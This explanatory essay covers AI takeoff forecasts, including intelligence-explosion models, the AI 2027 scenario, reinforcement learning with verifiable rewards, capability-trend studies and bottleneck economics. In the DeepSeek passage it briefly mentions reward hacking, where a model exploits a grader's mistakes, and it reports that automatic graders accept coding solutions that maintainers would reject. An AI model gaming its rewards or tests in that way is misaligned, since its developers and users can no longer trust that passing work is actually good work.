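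An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need no computing power at all, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think growth spurts are likely in AI research because AI will be better at some parts of it than others.

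The acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, and at other work that computers can check, without getting much better at most jobs. There would then be a wave in software while the rest of the economy carried on roughly as before. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### Why AI has to improve in two ways

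The formula with r treats having more AI researchers as equivalent to having better ones. Taken literally, this means enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

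If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do limit total output. Tadepalli's baseline for the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61. With that value, even unlimited AI labour could raise research output to only about 6 times what people produce alone if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all, the limits are 2 and 10 times.

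If only capability improves, AI has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers never grows. Each kind of progress therefore has its own r, and an intelligence explosion requires both values to be above 1.

Tadepalli's estimate is 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, with the capability estimate ranging from 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate relies on data from METR, which evaluates AI systems and measures their time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Tadepalli uses human completion times for 96 of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. The horizon doubled about every 131 days from 2023 to 2025, but the calculation includes only the 46% of that growth that came from better software.

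Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1. As Tadepalli stresses, this is not a 49% chance of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Better data on efficiency would also help most, because none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

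The capability estimate also needs caution, because AI research may include short tasks that AI does badly, and METR's tasks may not be representative of the rest. Tadepalli leaves out limits on experiments and training runs, so the simulations can't help settle the dispute over computing power.

This result is compatible with a loop that is currently too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength in recent years, when people were still doing much of the work. Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually sustain itself if recent trends continued and AI took over nearly all research tasks.

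### How fast an explosion could go

If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within four years and seven months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and examines one reason it probably wouldn't happen.

The formula treats improvement as continuous, but AI has to design and train a new system before that system can contribute. Ord calls this delay the generation time. According to Davidson and colleagues, training a leading model takes about three months. In the example, the doubling time falls to three months after six doublings. To match the formula after that, each generation would have to more than double efficiency, unless training also became faster.

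For growth to become infinite within a finite time, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough. If one generation takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, so growth never becomes infinite, however large each improvement is.

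Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum. AI might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but this is only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades.

An explosion is still possible if generation times have a minimum. Ord describes one that begins with the steady exponential growth of human research. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again but much faster, and it eventually levels off as AI approaches some limit.

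When AI improves AI research, growth might rise from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%. Ord shows that this acceleration need not lead to infinite growth, although in many economic models it would be a sign of that. The time each generation of AI takes would be a better clue, so he suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report it.

Ord also points out that these models mostly describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, because S measures efficiency, not intelligence. Even with unlimited efficiency, AI might still be bad at tasks where quality can't be checked automatically.

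### Three loops with different delays

AI could also improve the chips it runs on and help build more of them. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops, and call their own numbers very rough:

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Months, to train new models | 50% | A trillionfold |
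| Chip technology | Research at companies that design chips and chipmaking machines | Many months, to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Years, to build factories | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold, using energy captured on Earth |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. Investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. Computing power therefore doubled nearly five times for each doubling of investment. Davidson and colleagues expect this ratio to be lower when AI contributes only the thinking and chips get closer to physical limits, but probably still above 1.

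In chip production, doubling the number of robots could roughly double the number they build, so any improvement in the robots would make growth accelerate. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% when chip production is included. These estimates leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

They expect software to come first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect data on it from their own staff. Chip research is harder to automate because it depends on physical experiments and on specialist knowledge that people pass on in person. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

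Even if AI took over software and chip research on the same day, the delays would make the loops take effect at different times. AI could train several generations of better models before factories had made many of the chips it designed. Once easy software improvements became scarce, better chips could start a second acceleration, and new factories could start a third.

Whether this looks like one acceleration or several depends partly on how far software improvements alone can go. In Davidson and colleagues' "bumpy" scenario, software efficiency quickly rises about a thousandfold, then improves more slowly. Chips and factories later cause another acceleration, which starts fairly slowly and eventually becomes extremely fast.

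In the rapid scenario, software efficiency rises at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking so much that the next acceleration begins before progress noticeably slows. To most people, this would look like a single jump. In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology can't accelerate without chip production. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up as AI and robots expand the whole industry.

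The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours finds a similar divide among people who study takeoff. Those who think software matters most tend to expect an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, followed by an industrial explosion. Those who emphasise chips and robots, often economists, expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

### AI 2027 and the AI Futures forecasts

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most explicit forecast of an explosion driven by software. In the scenario, AI automates coding in 2027, and superintelligence follows about a year later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. When they started writing, its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast.

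The AI Futures Project has since built a mathematical model of the same process. The forecasts use three main milestones:

- An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence goes further beyond human ability.

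Between the first two milestones, AI also has to acquire research taste, the judgement to choose which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates again in its latest update, from August 2026. Brendan Halstead, another of its forecasters, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down.

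In one of the group's methods, Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes coding twice as fast, an uplift of 2. He expects the uplift minus 1 to double every five months, and thinks an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. For the uplift minus 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which leads to about May 2028. If the current uplift were 1.2, the date would be about a year later.

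The group also extrapolates from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo slightly more confident. That seems fair, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

The feedback loop matters more after the automated coder arrives. In the August version of the model, AI companies must train a new AI model before they benefit from better software. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely, much as in Ord's argument about generation time. But Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, mainly because AI could also automate chip research and production.

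The group has also been checking *AI 2027* against events. In August 2026 it judged that progress was about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives an earlier figure of about 65%, but the group has since removed some old predictions and changed how it grades others, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's speed, or in early 2028 at 60%.

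Some predictions were much less accurate. The scenario had China merging its AI projects and prioritizing computing power by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion, although the group now doubts that it chose a good measure.

Progress in research uplift also scored only 17% in an earlier assessment. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors attributed this mostly to the group lowering its estimate of what the uplift had been in April 2025, when the scenario began. The scenario was still wrong about the feedback loop, because AI was helping researchers less at the start than the group had thought.

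These grades cover only the early part of the scenario, before AI automates coding. The scenario's boldest prediction is that superintelligence arrives about a year after coding is automated, and steady progress in coding and revenue is only weak evidence for that.

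## Why AI improves faster in some fields than in others

The leap from automated coding to superintelligence in *AI 2027* requires progress in software to bring progress in other fields. So far, AI has improved fastest in programming and mathematics, and the usual explanation is that these fields are easier to practise in than most.

### How AI learns from automatic checks

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, gets a score, and becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well.

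A task is verifiable if a computer can check the result cheaply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives several examples. Proof-checking software can test a formal proof, a set of tests can show whether a program works, and a game ends in a win or a loss. Training on scores like these is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and one common version goes roughly like this:

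1. The model writes 16 answers to the same problem.
2. A program gives each correct answer a 1 and each wrong answer a 0.
3. The training software compares each score with the average. If four answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below.
4. The software adjusts the model to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, then moves on to the next problem.

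If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. Training therefore requires problems the model can already solve some of the time, and many attempts at them. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts needs about a hundred checks for each success. Those checks take less than two minutes in total if each takes a second, but more than eight years if each takes a month in a laboratory, unless the laboratory can run many experiments at once.

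The Chinese company DeepSeek used this kind of training for the reasoning model it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It rewarded the model for correct answers in mathematics, coding and logic, and for following the required format. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to grade these answers because a model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, DeepSeek added learned scores for helpfulness and safety only in a later stage, once the model could reason reliably.

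Even in coding, automatic checks miss some of what programmers want, since a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. Reed (2026) reports in *The Goodhart Singularity* that on SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming problems from real projects, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept.

### What other fields lack

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. One of his examples of a task that is hard to verify is finding a healthy diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether this was good for people.

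| What helps training | A programming exercise with tests | A new diet |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | The tests define it | They may weigh health, cost and pleasure differently |
| Each check is fast | Seconds | Years |
| Many checks can run at once | Thousands, on ordinary computers | Each diet needs its own group of people |
| The result reflects the quality of the solution | Yes, if the tests are thorough | Many other things affect people's health |
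| Solutions can be ranked | By the share of tests they pass | Only with large trials |

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives a shorter list of conditions in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). AI can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each one. A surgeon can't restart an operation on a patient, and a ten-year infrastructure project takes too long to attempt many times.

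Wei points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but once someone has written good tests, a computer can check any number of solutions. AI progress in a field that is hard to train on today might therefore speed up after someone builds a way to check the AI's work. Some people hope physics simulations will do this for physical work, although the gains so far have been limited.

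Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and most of those are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as he notes, a benchmark that is hard to verify is unlikely to become popular, so there are few results on how quickly AI improves at such tasks.

AI can make some discoveries without learning a general skill. Google's AlphaEvolve proposes solutions to a problem, checks them and improves on the best ones. It has worked on problems like finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones. A better arrangement is a discovery even if the method that found it wouldn't work on any other problem.

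Missing data is another obstacle. The code programmers write is the work itself, but in most jobs, Reed argues, the text people leave behind only describes the work. He compares training on such text to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. Anthropic's Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the card game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it.

Better records of other kinds of work may exist, but often inside companies and governments that have no reason to share them. Reed is fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most in its war. If he is right, those who hold such data have more power than they realise over the order in which fields speed up.

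A different explanation is that AI companies have put more effort into coding. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, Paleka argues that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research, and that other jobs matter mainly as a way to raise or earn money. On this view, a teacher sees less progress than a programmer partly because hardly anyone has tried to automate teaching yet.

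The two explanations are hard to separate, because companies have good reason to work on fields where training is easy. But if verification is the main obstacle, AI will keep struggling with teaching until someone finds a good way to score it, whereas if the main obstacle is a lack of effort, AI could improve quickly as soon as companies turn their attention to teaching.

### Whether the gains carry over

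Robin Hanson says he and Yudkowsky disagreed long ago about whether general intelligence is a few powerful ways of learning or a large collection of particular skills. If it is mostly a few ways of learning, an AI that becomes brilliant at mathematics might soon learn to do almost anything, whereas if it is mostly a collection of skills, developers have to do a lot of work in each field.

Hanson thinks the collection of abilities matters more. He suspects that cleverer people mostly have better brain hardware, which lets them use the same inherited abilities faster and more reliably. He compares an AI industry that excels only at mathematics to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics and sells their advice to the world. The country wouldn't get rich, because demand for mathematical advice is small and the training does little for other work, even though the people who are best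 at mathematics tend to learn other hard jobs well. He expects that even an explosion in AI's mathematical and coding ability would take decades to spread through much of the economy.

Reed reaches a similar conclusion from how AI companies work. They often build a separate practice environment for each weakness they find in a model, and one supplier describes spending a week of an engineer's time on each. He doubts that companies would do this if training on one task reliably improved performance on the rest. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He argues that AI that improved itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its tests without getting much better at anything outside it.

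He considers several ways around this. AI could learn more from each example, but that doesn't help if there are no examples. It could also learn from simulations, but AI researchers in a data centre couldn't tell whether a simulated election had made their system any better at winning a real one. Some of the information doesn't exist until people act, since nobody knows how customers will respond to a product until someone offers it to them.

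The best objection to Reed's case is that AI might invent a way to learn on the job, as people do, and master each field soon after entering it. Reed replies that AI would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method works best. This reply seems to be the weakest part of his case, because Yudkowsky's example of human evolution suggests that a mind can master fields that played no part in shaping it. Reed also admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

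Paleka agrees that recent progress has been narrow, but expects AI research to be automated fairly steadily and other jobs more abruptly. From about 2019 to 2023, developers trained models on broad data from the internet, and the models improved at almost everything. Since then, developers have gone back to choosing particular abilities to improve. Paleka argues that companies are always working on automating AI research, and would turn to the jobs they had neglected once that was done.

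In Reed's future, a novelist would see AI improve slowly as companies learned from readers and publishers, while in Paleka's they would see little change for several years and then a sudden jump. Both futures involve waves across sectors, so AI improving at coding first doesn't favour either. A better test would be how fast AI improves in a neglected field once companies start working on it.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on transfer. The researchers trained copies of a small language model with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each, but varied where the prompts came from and whether an automatic check or a learned grader scored the answers. The learned grader was a separate model trained on human preferences, and it never saw the correct answers.

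| Training | Mathematics problems solved (MATH500) | Programming problems solved (HumanEval) | Conversation win rate (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, learned grader | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Conversation, learned grader | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics improved programming scores by about 24 percentage points, even though the training problems contained almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but only about half as much as training on conversation did. More data didn't close this gap. A model trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, with its answers checked automatically, still won only 30.3% of its conversations.

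More surprisingly, training on conversation, without an answer key, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good grader may already recognise correct reasoning. This counts against a strict version of Wei's argument, because most of the gain didn't require automatic checks. The checks helped more on the hardest problems. On recent papers from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the model trained with automatic checks solved 14.3% of problems, compared with 11.7% for the one trained on conversation.

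The experiment used small models, and most of the gain in mathematics and code appeared after only 1,000 prompts. The training may have mostly brought out abilities the models had already learned from text, in which case the gain is weaker evidence that such training teaches new ones. Another AI judged the conversations, and chatting well is very different from running a company. The experiment weakens the claim that reinforcement learning improves only what developers train for, but it doesn't test Reed's claim about work for which no good data exist.

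### Where progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematical ability, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

The mathematics index shows how an index built from many benchmarks, like the Capabilities Index, can compare systems that took different tests. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and estimates the chance that the model answers correctly as

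P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and the model's ability equals the question's difficulty, the chance is 50%. One more unit of ability raises it to 73%, and another to 88%. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes them comparable with the Capabilities Index.

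This formula sets the size of a point on the index. If the index rises in a straight line, the odds that a model answers a given question correctly grow by the same factor every year. Its usefulness, or its intelligence in the everyday sense, may not grow by equal steps.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are values estimated from the data. For the time horizon, y is its logarithm, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

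| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two lines | a + bt, separately for reasoning models and others | Changes with the arrival of reasoning models |
| Line with a possible bend | a + bt, with at most one change of slope | Constant, or changes once |
| Logarithmic acceleration | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
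| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a particular date |

A flexible curve can fit past results closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data it had held back. For the Capabilities Index, it fitted them to results up to June 2024 and measured how far their predictions were from later results. It then added the next result, fitted the curves again, and repeated this. It compared the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cut-off.

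Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions were the same each time. Two used only certain releases, such as those that set a new record. The other two used daily values, and one of these filled in the days between records so that frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures: the Capabilities Index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Overall, the two separate lines predicted these three measures best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

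Whether the pace changed once or is still increasing matters a great deal for takeoff. Two straight lines would mean it changed once, when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but several of the accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures. Epoch AI says it can't pin down the growth rate. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence about whether it will keep accelerating.

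It can't show what caused the change either. Around the same time, developers started using more reinforcement learning, letting models use more computing power when answering, and having them write out their reasoning. The timing fits the explanation based on verifiable tasks, but also the other two changes.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best, even though a computer can check its answers automatically, as it can with other code. The difference may be that models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. If so, easy verification wasn't enough to speed up progress, which fits Paleka's emphasis on what companies choose to work on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

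Epoch AI warns that the three measures showing acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. Because the measures overlap, their results support each other less than results from different kinds of work would. They are consistent with a sector wave in software and mathematics, but would look much the same if every field had sped up.

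### Success rates in ordinary work

The study by Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech covers a much wider range of work. In the July 2026 version, they started with 18,786 job tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's description of what people do at work. They used GPT-4 to select the tasks where AI might cut the time needed by at least 10%, and GPT-5 to turn those into short, realistic assignments that a model could complete in writing.

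The results cover 6,648 of these tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

One five-minute assignment was to write three restaurant bills after the payment system went down. The guests had shared a $12 plate of calamari at half price, so each half should have cost $3. One model's bills listed $6 for each half, while another's listed the correct price. A one-week assignment was to design a nine-month training programme for future managers at a factory.

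Across 60,845 ratings, the workers judged 60% of the answers usable without edits. They rated 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's and 27% better. The main fitted curve for the first of these standards is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

where T is the time a person needs. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. T has to be in minutes for the equation to match the study's other results. At the median task length of 2.75 hours, or 165 minutes, it gives 60%, while putting in 2.75 would give 71%.

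The curve gives a success rate of about 68% for 10-minute tasks, 62% for 100-minute tasks and 55% for 1,000-minute tasks (roughly two working days). Making a task a hundred times longer lowers the success rate by only about 13 percentage points, which is why Mertens and colleagues describe a rising tide. Newer models outperformed older ones by a similar amount on short and long tasks.

Mertens and colleagues found that the best models' success rate on tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If this pace continued, the models would complete most tasks in the study at the minimum standard 88–97% of the time by 2030. The researchers treat this projection as an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow down.

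In the study, the estimated task length for 80% success never exceeded about five minutes. An employer who can't easily check the work would probably care more about this figure than about the 60% average.

### Why METR's curve is steeper

*How to game the METR plot* explains that METR also fits an S-shaped curve, estimating both the time horizon and how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When Mertens and colleagues fitted their equation to METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope for their own data. The table compares the two slopes for a system that succeeds half the time on 100-minute tasks.

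| Time a person needs | Success with MIT FutureTech's slope | Success with METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 63% | 90% |
| 10 minutes | 57% | 75% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 minutes | 43% | 25% |
| 10,000 minutes | 37% | 10% |

The slope also affects how quickly progress changes someone's job. With METR's slope, the time horizon has to double about 13.5 times for success on a particular task to rise from 10% to 90%. At the 131 days per doubling that Tadepalli used for 2023 to 2025, that takes a little under five years. In MIT FutureTech's data, the log-odds of success rose by about 0.41 a year for the best models, so the same change takes almost eleven years. The five-year estimate may be too long, because METR's slope combines strong and weak models, and a single model's curve can be steeper.

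So even METR's "crashing wave" is not very sudden for any one task. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view*, which announced an earlier version of the study, describes a crashing wave as AI going from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding "in just a few years".

The task length that AI could handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months in MIT FutureTech's data, faster than in METR's. When success falls only slightly as tasks get longer, a small rise in the success rate corresponds to a large increase in task length. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate. Comparing doubling times for different kinds of work can be misleading without knowing how quickly success falls with task length in each.

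The difference most likely comes from the kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with fairly definite answers, such as finding a subtle bug. One mistake may ruin the whole result, as when a bad line stops a program from running, and longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong. The MIT FutureTech tasks are more open-ended, and people judged whether the answers were good enough. A manager might still accept a training plan with one weak paragraph.

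Mertens and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks only changed its slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the MIT FutureTech curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Most of the individual models they tested also had flat curves, so combining models wasn't the cause.

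The study couldn't rule out that workers graded long tasks more leniently. *Rising Tides May Not Lift All Boats*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, raises this concern, which is reasonable even though the post is by a non-specialist who drafted it with help from AI. Someone can check a restaurant bill with a calculator, but they would have to run a nine-month training programme to find out whether it works. The raters only read a plan, which models had to keep to 700 words. If plausible plans got high marks whether or not they would have worked, the curve would look flatter than it should.

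The blog post also objects that "minimally sufficient" is a low bar for legal or engineering work, where someone may still have to check everything. The choice of bar affects the level of success but probably doesn't explain the flat curve, since the slope was −0.26 for average quality and −0.21 for superior quality.

METR's data also have problems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the graph for using contrived software tasks and for timing a small, unrepresentative group of people. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors agrees that people often overstate the precision of its time horizons. So the slopes of −0.27 and −1.08 are decent evidence that the two collections of tasks behave differently, but neither is a reliable figure for a whole sector.

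### A flat curve doesn't mean even progress

AI can improve at short and long tasks alike and still be better at some jobs than others. In the MIT FutureTech study, average success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair.

| Job family | Usable without edits | Average time a person needs | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | Not clearly different from zero |
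| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | −0.39 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 hours | −0.24 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | Not clearly different from zero |

The high figure for repair work covers only tasks that AI could complete in writing. A model might explain how to diagnose a broken lift, but the study left out purely physical work, so the figure doesn't measure whether AI could fix one.

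Computer and mathematical jobs scored below average, but this doesn't show that AI is worse at coding than at other work. The tasks in these jobs were much longer than most, and may also have been harder in other ways. The table also shows only the level of success in each field, not how fast it is rising.

Newer models improved on older ones by a similar amount in all but a few job families. For written work, that looks more like gradual improvement across the economy than separate waves, and it is some evidence against the idea that AI has improved only where developers can check answers automatically.

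But the study would probably miss a wave in software even if one were under way. Each model got all the information it needed in one prompt and gave a single text reply. It couldn't run code, read the results and try again, which is how AI gets better at programming and how programmers now use it. The newest models in the study are from August 2025, more than a year old by October 2026.

Larger projects also involve finding information, opening files and dealing with other people over days or weeks. According to MIT FutureTech's announcement, AI was failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects at the time, while workers accepted most of its answers to self-contained tasks. The study also measures capability rather than adoption, and a small firm may have to spend more on fitting AI into its own systems than the work is worth.

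## How gains in one sector spread to others, and what limits them

If AI makes programmers ten times as productive, the rest of the economy doesn't grow tenfold. Hospitals and shops may get better software, but they still need nurses, lorry drivers and buildings. A bottleneck task, which economists also call a weak link, is one that AI hasn't sped up and that limits overall output. How far gains in one sector raise total output depends on how easily people can replace what is still scarce with what has become cheap.

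### The arithmetic of bottleneck tasks

Economists usually describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose task i has a weight wᵢ, equal to its share of spending at the start, and a productivity Aᵢ, which starts at 1. If the labour and machinery devoted to each task stay the same, total output is

Y = (Σ wᵢ Aᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, the exponents become −1 and the formula simplifies to

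Y = 1 / Σ(wᵢ/Aᵢ)

which is the weighted harmonic mean of the task productivities. If productivity becomes unlimited on 20% of tasks, those tasks drop out of the sum and output is 1/0.8, or 1.25. Perfect automation of a fifth of the economy therefore raises output by at most 25%, and perfect automation of half of it at most doubles output. The arithmetic is the same as for a job that takes ten days. If two of those days become unnecessary, you can do 25% more jobs in a year.

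Most of this gain comes well before productivity is unlimited. Making half of all tasks ten times as productive already raises output by 82%.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti give the limit on output gains when the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. If tasks that make up a share s of spending become free, output can rise by a factor of at most (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

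| Share of spending on tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 20% | 1.10 times | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.50 times | 3.38 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so on these assumptions unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer at an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti estimate that work someone could do remotely on a computer makes up roughly a third of the economy. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, automating all of it perfectly would raise output by less than a fifth.

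These limits assume that nothing else changes, including that nobody changes jobs. If labour were the only input, and the people who used to do the automated 20% of tasks moved to the remaining ones and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by 56% instead of 25%. With half of the tasks automated, it would quadruple. Tadepalli's limits for AI research allow for such moves, which is why they are higher than the ones in the table. The real figure is probably in between, since a programmer can retrain as a nurse, but retraining takes time.

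Bottlenecks can also make a series of waves look like a sudden jump in AI to someone watching only world output. Suppose again that there are ten equal sectors, and that each becomes free once its wave has passed. At an elasticity of 0.5, with no workers moving between sectors, the first wave raises total output by 11%. It takes five waves to double output, but the ninth doubles it on its own, from five times the original level to ten. Evenly spaced waves produced a steady rise when the total was a simple average of the ten sectors, but with bottlenecks the total hardly moves at first and then shoots up.

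### Why spending moves to slow sectors

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with fast-growing productivity often shrink as a share of the economy. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) gives farming and manufacturing as examples, while the share of many services has grown because their productivity rises slowly. Economists call this Baumol's effect, or cost disease.

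Suppose half of all tasks in the production function become ten times as productive and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. Output from those tasks rises tenfold, but their price falls by a larger factor, so their share of spending drops from 50% to 9%, and the other 91% goes to tasks that haven't improved.

Total growth is an average of growth in each sector, weighted by spending, so it gradually falls as spending shifts to slower-growing sectors. Suppose spending is split evenly between two sectors, and productivity grows by 30% a year in one and 1% a year in the other. Total growth starts at 15.5%. By the time the fast sector receives only 9% of spending, total growth is under 4%, even though productivity in each sector is growing at the same rate as before. A wave in software could therefore fade from the national figures while programmers' productivity was still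 growing as quickly as ever.

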